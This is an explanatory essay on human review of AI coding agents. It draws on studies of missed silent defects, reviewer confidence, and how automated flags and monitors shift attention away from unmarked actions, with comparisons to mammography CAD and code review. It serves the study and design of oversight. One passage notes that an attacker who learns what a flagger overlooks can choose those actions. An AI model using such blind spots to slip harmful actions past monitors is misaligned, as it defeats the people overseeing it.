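Developers look at what coding agents produce. In *Why AI Agents Still Need You* (2025), participants followed the agent in real time for 95% of the responses that changed code and read the diff after 67% of them. They rejected the changes 10% of the time. These figures measure how much developers checked, but a developer can read an entire diff without seeing what is wrong with it. Experienced users seem to know this. Of the 21 surveyed for *Hedwig* (2026), a paper on adjustable oversight of coding agents, 13 worried about subtle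 bugs that pass review, which was the most common concern.

Even a careful check is useful only if it examines something that could plausibly be wrong. It must also produce evidence that would look different if the action were faulty.

### The missing refund

One of the tasks in *Looks Fine to Me* shows the difference. A coding agent had to write a function that adds up what each member owes. Approved charges count towards the total, cancelled charges don't, and refunds must be subtracted. The agent's faulty version ignored refunds. With some invented amounts, three tests that a developer might run would give these results:

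| Test | Correct program | Faulty program | Exposes the fault? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved charges of $40 and $25 | $65 | $65 | No |
| Approved charge of $40, cancelled charge of $25 | $40 | $40 | No |
| Approved charge of $40, refund of $40 | $0 | $40 | Yes |

The test with the cancelled charge is relevant because a program could easily mishandle cancellations, but it can't reveal this fault, however often the developer runs it. Rerunning the example supplied with the task, or asking the agent to check its code without saying what to look for, might not reveal it either. The refund test does reveal the fault, provided the developer knows what the answer should be. Someone who sees $40 and thinks "yes, the charge was $40" will miss the fault even though the test has exposed it. A developer could also find the fault by reading the code instead of running tests.

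Bayes' rule states how much a test result should change the reviewer's mind:

odds of a fault after the test = odds before × (chance of this result if faulty ÷ chance of this result if correct)

In the experiment, half of the programs that initially passed the automated checks were faulty, so the odds before further testing were 1 to 1. If the only possible fault is the missing refund, the fraction in brackets is 1 for the two uninformative tests, so the odds are still 1 to 1 after a hundred runs. In the refund test, a correct program could never produce $40, so that result proves the program is faulty. A result of $0 rules out the missing refund but not other faults.

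The same reasoning applies to prompt 43 of the coding session. If the developer asks the agent whether the database is really local, the agent will probably say yes either way, because it has already assumed so. Checking that the database responds doesn't help either, since a remote one would respond too. The address does show whether the database is local, as long as it comes from the file that the command actually uses.

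### Seventy-one silent defects

*Looks Fine to Me* began with interviews with 12 regular users of generative AI. Some knew when they were accepting work without checking it, and one called this a problem of discipline. Others realized it only afterwards, including one who became more careful when the AI cited an article that didn't exist.

For the main experiment, the researchers recruited 44 people with at least basic Python skills, then excluded six who took part in a pilot and two whose sessions were incomplete. They gave each of the other 36 six short programming tasks to complete with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct in two tasks, had a silent defect that passed the automated checks in two, and visibly failed the checks in the other two, with a comment explaining the problem. Participants could read and edit the code, run their own examples and question the agent. They had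 to pass the checks before submitting their work, but the researchers warned them in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality.

One silent-defect task had no usable outcome, which left 71. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of them (39%). The researchers used the logs of messages, test runs and edits to trace how far each case got:

| Stage | Cases that reached it | Cases that stopped just before it |
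|---|---|---|
| Did some checking beyond the compulsory checks | 65 | 6 relied on the compulsory checks alone |
| Checked a risk relevant to the task | 40 | 23 made only generic checks |
| Produced evidence that could reveal the defect | 35 | 5 examined a different risk |
| Recognised the defect | 30 | 5 misread the evidence |
| Fixed it | 26 | 4 recognised it but did not fix it |

In the other two successes, according to the main text, participants instead found the defects by inspecting and editing the code, though a figure caption attributes one of these successes to a generic check.

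More than half of the 43 failures came from generic checking. One participant ran the test cases and the compulsory checks, and when both passed, "assumed the solution was correct". *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, 2026) found that developers also treat test results as guarantees of correct code in their ordinary work. A more successful participant in the experiment noticed that the supplied example never tested whether the program ignored capital letters, tried it, and saw the program fail.

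The distinction between generic and relevant checks is approximate. Someone who silently reads the code and thinks about refunds leaves little sign of it in a log. Also, two researchers who independently classified a sample of the messages and test runs agreed on 75% of them.

Success also depended heavily on the defect:

| Task | Fault in the agent's code | What exposes it | Fixed | Mean confidence (out of 5) | Mean time (minutes) |
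|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conflicts | Merges back-to-back classes | One class starting exactly when another ends | 1 of 12 | 4.08 | 8.7 |
| Attendance | Drops members from their second class | A member who attends two classes | 3 of 12 | 4.08 | 7.3 |
| Equipment | Keeps a machine's first listed reading, not its latest | Readings listed out of order | 4 of 12 | 4.00 | 7.9 |
| Waitlist | Keeps a member's first listed request, not the earliest | An earlier request listed later | 5 of 11 | 4.27 | 6.4 |
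| Tags | Treats "HIIT" and "hiit" as different tags | The same tag in both forms | 6 of 12 | 3.83 | 10.1 |
| Billing | Ignores refunds | A charge and an equal refund | 9 of 12 | 4.50 | 6.1 |

Participants spent over two minutes longer on Conflicts than on Billing, yet only one of them fixed the Conflicts defect, so haste doesn't explain the difference well. To find that defect, a developer has to think of testing the exact boundary between two classes. Because results ranged from 8% to 75%, the overall figure of 39% is a poor guide to how many errors developers would catch in other code.

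### Confidence, time and skill

After each task, participants rated how confident they were that their solution met all the requirements. In 34 of the 43 cases where they failed to fix a silent defect (79%), they rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly lower for failures than for successes, at 4.12 compared with 4.30 in the first round of three tasks and 3.94 compared with 4.22 in the second.

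Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked the agent's suggestions were also collected, and were more informative. They averaged 4.14 for defects that people caught and 3.49 for those they missed. Sixteen people caught one silent defect and missed the other, and on average they rated their checking 0.93 points more thorough for the one they caught. Comparing ratings between people was less useful, because those who generally claimed to be thorough didn't necessarily check more than others.

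Successful cases took an average of 10.8 minutes and unsuccessful ones 5.8. Some of the extra time must have come after participants found the defect, when they had to fix the code and test it again. Participants also spent a larger share of the time not typing when they succeeded (62% against 43%), perhaps because they were reading or thinking. Eye movements and heart rate didn't reliably distinguish success from failure.

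Other studies suggest that time is only a rough guide to the quality of a check. *To Tab or Not to Tab* (Hutchison, Patel et al., 2026) found that students who spent longer looking at an AI's code suggestions did better on questions testing their attention, but this is only a correlation. *Same Scrutiny, More Time* (Khojah, Gomes de Oliveira Neto et al., 2026) tracked the eye movements of 32 software practitioners as they reviewed code written entirely by people, some of it falsely labelled as AI-generated. Participants looked at the labelled code for longer, by up to 60% when it was more complex, but the length of their eye movements, which the researchers used as a measure of thoroughness, didn't change. The experiment did not measure whether participants found more faults.

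Participants in *Looks Fine to Me* fixed 18 of 35 silent defects in the second round, up from 10 of 36 in the first. They were no more likely to make extra checks (91% against 92%), but more of them produced evidence that could reveal the defect (57% against 42%). When they had such evidence, they also recognised the defect more often, in 19 of 20 cases compared with 11 of 15. The statistical evidence is stronger for better recognition than for better tests.

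Between the rounds, participants saw the results for their first three solutions, so many learned that code could pass the checks and still be wrong. That may have made them more alert, but everyone received this feedback, so the improvement could also have come from practice. Their confidence on silent-defect tasks barely fell, from 4.17 to 4.09.

People who rated their Python skills more highly fixed more silent defects. Beginners fixed 16.7%, intermediate programmers 39.1% and advanced programmers 57.1%, though there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Delegating work to an agent may give people little practice in finding its mistakes, since they seldom learn which ones they missed.

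### Why people choose uninformative tests

In a classic 1960 experiment, Peter Wason told people that the numbers 2, 4, 6 fitted a rule and asked them to discover the rule by proposing other sets of three numbers. Many guessed "numbers increasing by 2" and tried sets such as 6, 8, 10. The answer was always yes, because the actual rule was "increasing numbers". They grew confident after several such tests, but no set that fitted their guess could have shown it was wrong. They needed to try a set that didn't fit it, such as 2, 4, 7.

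Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, call this a positive test strategy, in which people test cases where they expect a yes. They reject the usual view that it is simply a bias towards confirmation. If the real rule were "consecutive even numbers", the guess "increasing by 2" would be too broad, and a positive test such as 1, 3, 5 would expose the mistake. Whether the strategy works depends on how the guess differs from the truth, which the tester doesn't know.

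A developer may test a program in a similar way. If they think of billing as adding up charges and overlook refunds, they test only charges. The program adds these up correctly, so every test passes, even if the program handles refunds incorrectly.

Klayman and Ha describe a variation that made Wason's puzzle much easier. The experimenters called sets that fitted the rule "DAX" and all other sets "MED", instead of "yes" and "no". People still used positive tests, but they treated DAX and MED as two rules to discover and tested examples of each. Developers might do better if they treated the fault as something to look for. A developer trying to show that the program mishandles refunds will test a refund, even if they would never have thought to do so when trying to show that the program works. Nobody has tested this on people reviewing agents, and the developer would still have to think of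 refunds first.

### Judging AI-written assertions

A separate study supports the finding about confidence but not the one about skill. In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman and Murali (2026) asked 86 programmers to judge whether an AI-written assertion was correct for each of a series of short Python functions. An assertion is a line of code that raises an error if the function's result doesn't meet a stated condition.

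The programmers recognised 74% of the correct assertions but only 49% of the incorrect ones, about what a coin toss would give. Their confidence was about 4 out of 5 for both. If rejecting an incorrect assertion counts as a hit, the hit rate was 49% and the false-alarm rate 26%. That gives a sensitivity (d′) of about 0.6 and a criterion (c) of about +0.3, meaning that they were reluctant to reject an assertion. The rarity of errors can't explain this reluctance, since about half of the assertions were wrong.

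One function returned the numbers that two lists have in common, without duplicates. The incorrect assertion worked for most inputs but raised an error when the first list contained a shared number twice, so, like the missing refund, the fault was easy to see only with the right example. Only 10% of programmers who saw this assertion recognised that it was wrong, while 92% of those who saw the correct version accepted it.

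Programmers took longer to reject an incorrect assertion (123 seconds) than to accept one (97 seconds). Because they didn't have to repair anything, these times are better evidence than those in *Looks Fine to Me* that finding a fault takes longer than missing it. They don't show that more time would have helped the programmers who missed the fault.

Adding accurate plain-language comments to some of the assertions didn't significantly improve judgement either. Comments that left out part of what the assertion required led to less accurate judgements than exact comments did. These incomplete comments also raised confidence to 4.25, from 3.99 with no comment.

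The researchers then asked another ten programmers to think aloud while judging five assertions each. In 18 of the 29 cases where the programmers decided that an assertion was wrong, they worked out a counterexample, an input for which the assertion would fail. In 14 of those 18 cases, they already suspected a problem and used the counterexample to confirm it. Plausible errors may survive because people tend to look for a counterexample only after something else has made them suspicious.

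People used intuition in 12 of the 50 judgements, and 7 of those 12 were wrong, compared with 4 of the other 38. This difference may not support dual-process theory, because only three of the 12 judgements relied on intuition alone. In the other nine, people also compared parts of the code, traced its logic or tried examples. They may have turned to intuition because those methods had failed on a hard problem.

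Kaufman and Murali found no evidence that programming experience, Python expertise or practice in writing assertions predicted accuracy. This conflicts with *Looks Fine to Me*, where self-rated skill mattered. The tasks differed, and skill may help programmers more when they can write and run tests than when they have only a single line to judge. The effect in *Looks Fine to Me*, the smaller study, could also be due to chance. The assertions came from older OpenAI models, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so current agents may make different mistakes, but people may still find code just as hard to judge.

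### After a visible failure

If reviewers miss errors partly because they aren't suspicious, catching the agent in an obvious mistake should help. *Looks Fine to Me* offers some evidence that it does, and that the effect is brief. Participants fixed 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a task with correct code came in between.

The second group had only six people, and the researchers call the result suggestive. The tasks also differed in difficulty. The contrast remained after an adjustment for difficulty, but only two of the six tasks appeared in both groups. The counts are also slightly inconsistent. The paper reports that participants fixed 40% of the silent defects that followed a visible failure, which would be 14 of 35, but the two groups add up to only 13. If the missing success belongs to the second group, its rate doubles to 2 of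 11, and the difference would no longer be significant in a simple test.

Overall, participants did no better on silent defects that came after a visible failure than on those that came before one (40% against 39%). But everyone went through the conditions in the same order in both rounds, so half of the "before" cases seem to come from the second round, when participants had already seen a visible failure in the first. The comparison therefore doesn't show that failures have no effect on later checking, or that their effect disappears after one good result.

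### Failures that deliberation doesn't explain

The dual-process account fits six of the 43 failures in *Looks Fine to Me*, in which participants relied on the compulsory checks alone and accepted the code by default once it passed. It may also fit the 23 cases of generic checking, because rerunning an example or typing "check the code" can be as automatic as clicking to approve. These participants may never have deliberated about what could be wrong, but some may have thought hard and failed to come up with a better test.

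The account explains the other 14 participants less well. Five investigated a specific risk, but the wrong one, and four recognised the defect but couldn't fix it. These nine had evidently got past the default. The remaining five misread evidence they had produced themselves, perhaps because they glanced at it too quickly or didn't know what the result should have been.

Dual-process theory allows for reviewers who check carefully and still miss the error. In *Overcoming Miserly Processing*, Stanovich lists three requirements for rational thinking: detecting that a first answer needs replacing, suppressing it, and having the "mindware" to find a better one. Mindware means learned knowledge and methods, such as the habit of testing boundaries. He distinguishes errors caused by saving mental effort from those caused by gaps in mindware. Because of those gaps, deliberation finds the fault only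 when the reviewer knows which test to run and what its result should be.

A forced pause could help a reviewer who has this knowledge but isn't using it. It would do little for one who has already spent nine minutes on the Conflicts task without thinking of back-to-back classes. A specific question, such as "What happens when one class starts exactly as another ends?", would help that reviewer more. But a designer who knew enough to write that question could have added an automated test for the fault. Human reviewers are most needed for faults that nobody has thought to test, and a designer can offer only general questions about those, such as which requirements the existing checks leave out.

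## How flags change attention to marked and unmarked actions

A flag is a mark, set by a rule or a model, that picks out one action for closer review, whereas a general question about what the existing checks leave out applies equally to every action. If an automated check had flagged prompt 43 of the coding session, the developer might have opened the settings file. But flags also change how people treat unflagged actions, and a reviewer who trusts the flags may stop looking at those actions at all.

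### How often a flag is right

Suppose that an agent takes 10,000 actions, 10 of them harmful. A flagger marks 9 of the 10 harmful actions and 100 of the harmless ones:

| | Harmful | Harmless | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Flagged** | 9 | 100 | 8% |
| **Not flagged** | 1 | 9,890 | 0.01% |
| **All actions** | 10 | 9,990 | 0.1% |

This flagger is very good, with a hit rate of 90%, a false-alarm rate of 1%, and a sensitivity (d′) of about 3.6. Yet 100 of its 109 flags are false alarms, because harmless actions outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1. The share of flags that are correct, here 8%, is called the positive predictive value. In the coding session, where one action in sixty is harmful, about 60% of the same flagger's flags would be correct.

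A flag is strong evidence of harm, even though a flagged action is still probably harmless. A harmful action is 90 times as likely as a harmless one to be flagged, so by Bayes' rule a flag multiplies the odds of harm by 90, from 1:999 to about 9:100. The absence of a flag divides the odds by about ten.

Actions marked by such a flag are well worth checking. Under the earlier assumptions, a check takes half a minute, finds half of the harmful actions, and saves four hours for each one found, so checking saves time overall when more than one action in 240 is harmful. Checking all 10,000 actions would waste time because checking an unflagged action saves less than a second on average, compared with ten minutes for a flagged one.

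Reviewers rarely see a table like this. They learn how reliable flags are from one flag at a time, and there is about a 40% chance that the first ten will all be false alarms. A developer who saw ten false alarms in a row could easily conclude that the flags are worthless. If the same developer checked a few hundred unflagged actions, they would almost certainly find nothing wrong and might reasonably stop checking.

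### Compliance and reliance

People respond to a warning system in two ways. *Measures of reliance and compliance in aided visual scanning* (Meyer, Wiczorek and Günzler) defines compliance as the tendency to act when an alert appears, and reliance as the tendency not to act when there is no alert. A developer who investigates flagged commands is complying with the flags, while one who approves unflagged commands without looking is relying on them.

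If people responded ideally, compliance would depend on how often flags are right, and reliance would depend on how often unflagged actions are safe. False alarms would then reduce compliance, and missed harmful actions would reduce reliance.

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested 32 students. Each student used a joystick to keep a drifting target in place while also watching a gauge that was deliberately hard to read. They had to press a button when the gauge left its safe range, a failure that happened in half of the 80 scored trials. Some students had no help. The others had an automated aid that spoke a word when it detected a failure, and the researchers told them whether the aid made mistakes and what kind.

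| | No aid | Perfect aid | Aid with false alarms | Aid with misses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Failures announced** | – | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 8 of 40 |
| **False alarms** | – | 0 | 32 | 0 |
| **Students' sensitivity (d′)** | 3.0 | 3.2 | 2.0 | 2.6 |
| **Response time, all failures** | 0.8 s | 0.4 s | 1.9 s | 0.9 s |
| **Response time, announced failures** | – | 0.4 s | 1.7 s | 0.4 s |

The misses had the predicted effect. Students whose aid missed failures kept watching the gauge and caught 95% of the failures that the aid missed, but they did worse at the joystick task. When the aid gave an alert, they responded as quickly as students with the perfect aid, so the misses did not reduce their compliance.

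False alarms reduced compliance, as expected, but they also reduced reliance. The aid that gave false alarms never missed a failure, so students using it could safely have ignored the gauge until it gave an alarm. Yet even when there was no alarm, they made larger joystick errors than students with the perfect aid, which suggests that they were still watching the gauge. They were also worse at detecting failures than students with no aid.

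Dixon and colleagues offer several explanations. The group whose aid gave false alarms heard 72 alarms, against 8 in the group whose aid missed failures, and the interruptions alone may have been disruptive. People also notice a false alarm at once but may never notice a miss, so false alarms may damage their trust in the whole system. *Dual-Task Performance Consequences of Imperfect* notes that people's dependence on automation can vary with how obvious its errors are. According to Dixon and colleagues, an eye-tracking study of simulated drone flights, *Pilot Dependence on Imperfect Diagnostic Automation in Simulated UAV Flights*, found that frequent false alarms drew pilots' eyes towards the gauges and away from their other work. At least one other experiment found a weaker effect in the opposite direction, with misses slightly lowering compliance.

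The separation between compliance and reliance is therefore only approximate, and it may differ for people who review agents. The students saw the screen flash green or red after every trial, so those whose aid missed failures knew within seconds. A developer finds out about a false flag as soon as they investigate it, but may learn of a missed deletion weeks later or not at all. False flags would then reduce compliance while reliance stayed high, because the developer wouldn't know that the flagger had missed anything.

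### The cry-wolf effect

The cry-wolf effect is a slow or absent response to a warning system that has often been wrong. The students in Dixon and colleagues' study mainly became slower. Those who had heard many false alarms took about four times as long to respond to genuine ones, but still responded to 93% of them. They seem to have checked the gauge first, just as a designer would want a developer to check a flagged command. Even so, they accepted 35% of the false alarms as real.

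Dismissing flags unread would be more harmful, and developers may be more prone to it than these students. The students' aid, though prone to false alarms, was right 56% of the time, compared with 8% for the flagger described above. The students also earned bonuses for good performance. The clinicians studied by Ancker and colleagues had neither an aid that accurate nor bonuses, as far as the records show, and they accepted fewer than 1% of drug warnings. However, nobody checked how many of those warnings deserved a response.

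Unlike the cry-wolf effect, habituation comes from repetition and can set in even when the warnings are right. More accurate flags should reduce the cry-wolf effect, but they would reduce habituation only if there were fewer of them.

False alarms are also hard to count when people disagree about what is risky. In *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026), reviewers judged 125 agent actions and agreed only moderately, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.52 (0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means complete agreement). One developer may find a flag on a package installation useful while a colleague sees it as noise, so the same flagger could keep the developer's attention and lose the colleague's.

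A designer can reduce false alarms by raising the threshold for a flag. Suppose the stricter flagger marks 7 of the 10 harmful actions and only 20 harmless ones. Then 26% of its flags are correct, but it leaves three harmful actions unmarked instead of one.

### Flags that state a likelihood

With graded flags, the developer doesn't have to choose a single threshold. Suppose the original flagger divides its 109 flags into 16 red ones, six of them on harmful actions, and 93 yellow ones, three of them on harmful actions. Red flags are then right 38% of the time and yellow ones 3%. The developer can check the red ones closely and the yellow ones quickly. By the earlier arithmetic, even a yellow flag justifies a half-minute check, but people may start to treat yellow as no flag at all, and a third of the flagged harmful actions are yellow.

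A percentage would be more informative than a colour, but it is hard to get right. The flagger can estimate how strongly the evidence points to harm, but converting that into a probability also requires knowing how common harmful actions are where the agent is working. The same evidence can mean an 8% chance of harm on one project and 60% on another, so a figure calibrated on one company's data could badly mislead another company's reviewers.

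### When flags improve detection

Flags help with the actions they mark and may hurt with the ones they don't. To weigh these effects, let:

- H be the share of harmful actions that the flagger marks
- f be the share of those marked actions that the reviewer catches
- u₁ be the share of unmarked harmful actions that the reviewer catches once flags exist
- u₀ be the share of all harmful actions that the reviewer would catch without flags

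With flags, the reviewer catches H × f of the harmful actions through marked ones and (1 − H) × u₁ through unmarked ones. Flags therefore improve detection when

H × f + (1 − H) × u₁ > u₀

Two invented teams show how much the result depends on how well people reviewed before:

| | H | f | u₁ | Caught with flags | Caught without flags (u₀) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Inattentive reviewers, good flagger** | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.05 | 72.5% | 15% |
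| **Attentive reviewers, weak flagger** | 0.5 | 0.85 | 0.5 | 67.5% | 80% |

The inattentive team almost stops looking at unflagged actions, but it was catching so little before that it has little to lose. The attentive team becomes slightly better on marked actions and much worse on the rest. Solving for H gives the lowest share of harmful actions that the flagger must mark for the team to break even:

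H = (u₀ − u₁) ÷ (f − u₁)

This is 13% for the inattentive team and 86% for the attentive team. If f is no higher than u₀ and people look less carefully at unflagged actions, a flagger that misses anything cannot help.

Anthropic's paid testers resemble the inattentive team. They refused 13.6% of the dangerous commands, while Anthropic's classifier blocked 89%. If the classifier had flagged those commands instead of blocking them, and the testers had approved everything unflagged, the testers would still have refused a larger share of the dangerous commands as long as they refused more than about 15% of the flagged ones.

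The averages can hide a loss on one kind of harm. If the good flagger never recognises stolen passwords, H is zero for password theft, and the inattentive team catches 5% of thefts instead of 15%. An attacker who learns what the flagger overlooks can choose that kind of action. The condition also leaves out the time people spend on false alarms and the harmless actions they refuse as a result.

The cry-wolf effect changes the condition by lowering f. If developers dismiss so many flags that f falls to 0.5, the flagger with an H of 0.9 produces an overall catch rate of about 46%, with u₁ at 0.05. The stricter flagger, with an H of 0.7, marks fewer harmful actions, but if it restored f to 0.8, the overall catch rate would rise to about 58%.

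### Cancers that the computer did not mark

Researchers can test the condition on real specialists in breast screening. Computer-aided detection (CAD) software marks areas of a mammogram that may contain cancer, and a specialist called a film reader decides whether to recall the patient for more tests.

*Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography* (Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues, 2004) began with data from a British trial in which 50 film readers judged 180 cases with and without computer-aided detection (CAD). The software's marks did not significantly change the average share of cancers that readers recalled or of normal cases that they correctly did not recall. But the software had missed only about 16 cancers, too few to show how readers behave when it misses one.

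The researchers therefore assembled 60 cases, half of them cancers, and deliberately included many of the software's failures. The software had marked 10 of the 30 cancers correctly, put marks only in the wrong place on 11, and put no marks on 9. Twenty readers from the trial judged the cases with the marks. So many of them missed cancers that the researchers asked 19 other readers to judge the same cases without marks.

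| | Recalled by readers with marks | Recalled by readers without marks |
|---|---|---|
| **Cancers that CAD marked correctly** | 81% | 90% |
| **Cancers with marks only in the wrong place** | 53% | 66% |
| **Cancers with no marks** | 21% | 46% |
| **All cancers** | 52% | 68% |

These figures do not meet the break-even condition. The software marked a third of the cancers (H = 0.33), and readers recalled 81% of those (f = 0.81) and about 39% of the others (u₁ = 0.39). That gives an overall recall rate of 53%, which matches the observed 52% apart from rounding. Without marks, readers recalled 68%.

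The researchers chose a low H on purpose, so the overall loss is a poor guide to ordinary screening. The result for unmarked cancers is more relevant, but the researchers did not randomly assign readers to the two groups. The group with marks recalled fewer cancers even when the marks were right, by nine points. That gap could be due to chance. If it reflects a general difference between the groups, the marks would account for about 16 of the 25 points lost on cancers with no marks, and only 4 of the 13 lost on those with misplaced marks. The group without marks had fewer radiologists (6 of 19, against 12 of 20), so seniority doesn't obviously explain its better results.

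Six experienced readers looked at the 30 cancers again, knowing where they were, and the researchers concluded that six were probably undetectable. Excluding those six, readers recalled 33% of the unmarked cancers with CAD and 54% without it.

Part of the difference may reflect a stricter criterion for recall rather than poorer discrimination. Readers with marks recalled 10% of the normal cases, and readers without them recalled 14%. Those rates give a d′ of about 1.3 with marks and 1.5 without, and a criterion (c) of about 0.6 with marks and 0.3 without. The difference in false alarms could be due to chance, so the division between criterion and discrimination is uncertain. But a stricter criterion fits one explanation that Alberdi and colleagues propose, in which a reader notices something ambiguous, sees that the computer has not marked it, and takes that as reassurance. The other explanation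 is that readers stop searching early when they see no marks. The researchers recorded decisions but not eye movements, so they could not tell which happened.

The readers' earlier experience probably made matters worse. In each of the trial's sets of 60 cases, only one or two cancers had no marks. In the new set, nine cancers had no marks, and the researchers had not warned the readers. Five of the ten readers who later answered a questionnaire thought the marks were more useful than before because fewer were distracting. They had learned to rely on one level of performance and did not notice when it fell. The same could happen to developers if an updated agent starts to make mistakes that an old flagger doesn't recognise.

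Marks can also help some readers and hurt others without changing the average. According to AuntMinnieEurope's *CARS report CAD prompts range of behaviors in readers*, a later analysis of the trial found positive and negative effects that varied with the reader's sensitivity and the difficulty of the case. This is consistent with the condition, because each reader has a different u₀.

### Where radiologists look

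In *Influence of AI Decision Support on Radiologists' Performance and Visual Search* (2025), Gommers, Verboom and colleagues recorded the eye movements of 12 breast radiologists from 10 institutions. The radiologists read 150 mammograms, half of them showing cancer, with and without an AI system that gave suspicious regions a score from 1 to 100. According to Healthcare in Europe's *An additional set of eyes*, the system's marks are red for scores of 80 or more and yellow for intermediate scores, with diamonds for calcifications and circles for soft-tissue lesions.

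| | Without AI | With AI | Clear difference? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Cancers detected** | 81.7% | 87.2% | Borderline (P = 0.06) |
| **Normal cases correctly cleared** | 89.0% | 91.1% | No |
| **Area under the curve** | 0.93 | 0.97 | Yes |
| **Reading time** | 29.4 s | 30.8 s | No |
| **Share of breast area looked at** | 11.1% | 9.5% | Yes |
| **Time spent looking at the lesion** | 4.4 s | 5.4 s | Yes |
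| **Time before first looking at the lesion** | 3.4 s | 3.8 s | No |

The area under the curve is the chance that a radiologist rates a randomly chosen cancer as more suspicious than a randomly chosen normal case. It rose, so the radiologists became better at telling cancers from normal cases. The marks also made them spend longer on the lesion and look directly at about a seventh less of the breast, but don't seem to have led them to the lesion any sooner.

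Gommers and colleagues call this a more efficient search, which is fair when the AI has marked the right place. When it hasn't, readers look less at the area where the cancer is. The average detection rate can rise even while detection of unmarked cancers falls. Suppose the AI marked 90% of the cancers and the radiologists caught 93% of those. They would then need to catch only 35% of the rest to reach the overall rate of 87.2%. All of these figures except the overall rate are hypothetical, but they show why a good average does not rule out the harm that Alberdi and colleagues found. Gommers and colleagues also raised the possibility of automation bias, according to AuntMinnie's *AI helps radiologists focus on lesions more than entire breast on mammo*.

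The AI also marked a far larger share of cancers correctly than the CAD software did in the specially selected cases. Otherwise, readers could hardly have gained so much from it. The AI's marks were also graded, but the study had no comparison group that saw plain marks, so it can't show whether grading helped.

Marks may not always narrow people's search. *Eye tracking as a tool to quantify the effects of CAD display*, a pilot study of chest X-rays, found that readers who saw boxes around suspected lesions found the lesion sooner and looked at it for longer. They also took more time overall and seem to have covered more of the lungs. Perhaps people search the rest of the image after dealing with the box if they have time, but a developer with fifty prompts waiting has less of it.

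### Review comments on code

In *Deep Learning-based Code Reviews*, Tufano, Martin-Lopez and colleagues (2024) planted 48 faults in 12 short programs and asked 29 developers, who averaged 11 years of programming experience, to review the programs. The developers completed 72 reviews. They had no help in a third of the reviews, started from comments written by GPT-4 in another third, and started from comments that identified every planted fault in the rest. The researchers wrote this last set of comments themselves but presented them as automatic.

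| | No comments | GPT-4's comments | Comments on every planted fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Planted faults reported (median)** | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| **Issues of all kinds reported (mean)** | 7.7 | 11.8 | 9.6 |
| **Different lines of code commented on, all reviews** | 484 | 371 | 407 |

GPT-4's comments covered 42% of the planted faults on average, and the developers added few others. They kept most of the model's comments and concentrated on the lines it had flagged. Reviewers working without the model commented on more varied parts of the same program. The model's comments raised the total number of issues reported, but most of the additional issues were minor.

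The gain on marked faults and the loss on unmarked ones seem to have roughly cancelled out. Without comments, the developers found half of all the planted faults. With comments, if they kept every planted fault that GPT-4 had found, they would have needed to find only about 14% of the others to match that. The drop on unmarked faults may be smaller than these figures suggest, because the faults that GPT-4 missed may also have been harder for people to find, and because the calculation mixes an average with a median.

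Reviewers saved no time even when the comments covered every planted fault, because they had to check whether each comment was right. Neither set of comments made them more confident. Tufano and colleagues suggest showing the automated review only after reviewers have submitted their own comments, so that it adds to their search instead of directing it.

The experiment is old by AI standards, and current models would find more of the faults, which raises H. But it is still used as evidence about reviewers' attention. *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?* (2026) relies on a controlled study with the same findings, alongside an industrial study of 4,335 pull requests (proposed changes to a shared body of code). In the industrial study, developers acted on many automated comments but complained that some were faulty or irrelevant, and pull requests took longer to close on average.

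### Ticks and crosses on an agent's work

The closest thing to a test of flags on an agent's trace appears to be a small experiment in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026). Twelve employees of a large technology firm checked answers from Magentic-UI, a system that browses the web to answer questions such as how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes. Each person judged eight answers, half of them wrong, with about five minutes for each.

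For four of the answers, participants saw the ordinary trace, with its text and screenshots. For the other four, the trace also had a list of the task's requirements, each with a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if that was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. It also listed the agent's assumptions, highlighted relevant passages and linked each mark to the evidence. The researchers made the marks by hand but followed the agent's own account, so a requirement that the trace wrongly recorded as met still got a green tick.

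Overall accuracy was 73% with the ordinary trace and 77% with the marked one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The published averages imply that participants recognised 13 of the 24 wrong answers in each condition. They also imply that participants wrongly rejected two correct answers with the ordinary trace and none with the marked one, which accounts for the entire gain.

When participants found an error, they found it faster with the marked trace, in 230 seconds on average instead of 271. When they missed one, they were more confident that the wrong answer was right, averaging 4.8 out of 7 compared with 3.6. The researchers suspect that a column of green ticks contributed to this false confidence. Unlike the absence of a flag, a tick implies that someone or something has checked the action.

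These estimates are all imprecise because the study had only 12 participants. The marked trace also had many other new features, so the effect of the marks alone is unknown. Participants could use the web freely, and many did the task themselves, which may have hidden differences between the displays. They also judged finished answers rather than deciding whether an action should run.

Studies of other AI output test highlights that don't flag faults. *HoT* (2025) highlighted the facts that a model's answer drew on. People checked these answers nearly 25% faster than plain ones, taking 47 seconds on average. They accepted 84% of the right answers but recognised only 55% of the wrong ones. *From Code Review to Code Critique* (2026) describes Spotlight, a tool that marks regions of AI-generated code changes for reviewers, based on the kinds of concern that people have acted on before.

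The claim that flags on permission prompts will draw attention away from unflagged prompts is therefore based mainly on studies of mammography and code review. Support for the claim that false flags will make people respond less to flags comes mainly from simulated monitoring tasks and medical alerts. Both effects are plausible for agents, but their sizes could be quite different from those in the experiments, particularly because harmful actions are much rarer than the cancers and planted faults used there.

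### What a flag should contain

At prompt 43, a flag could take at least three forms:

| Form | What the developer sees | What the developer still has to do |
|---|---|---|
| **Bare mark** | "Needs review" | Work out what could be wrong, then check it |
| **Reason** | "May delete shared data" | Find out which database the command uses |
| **Evidence** | "Server: team-db-1, set in the test settings file" | Recognise that this is the team's server |

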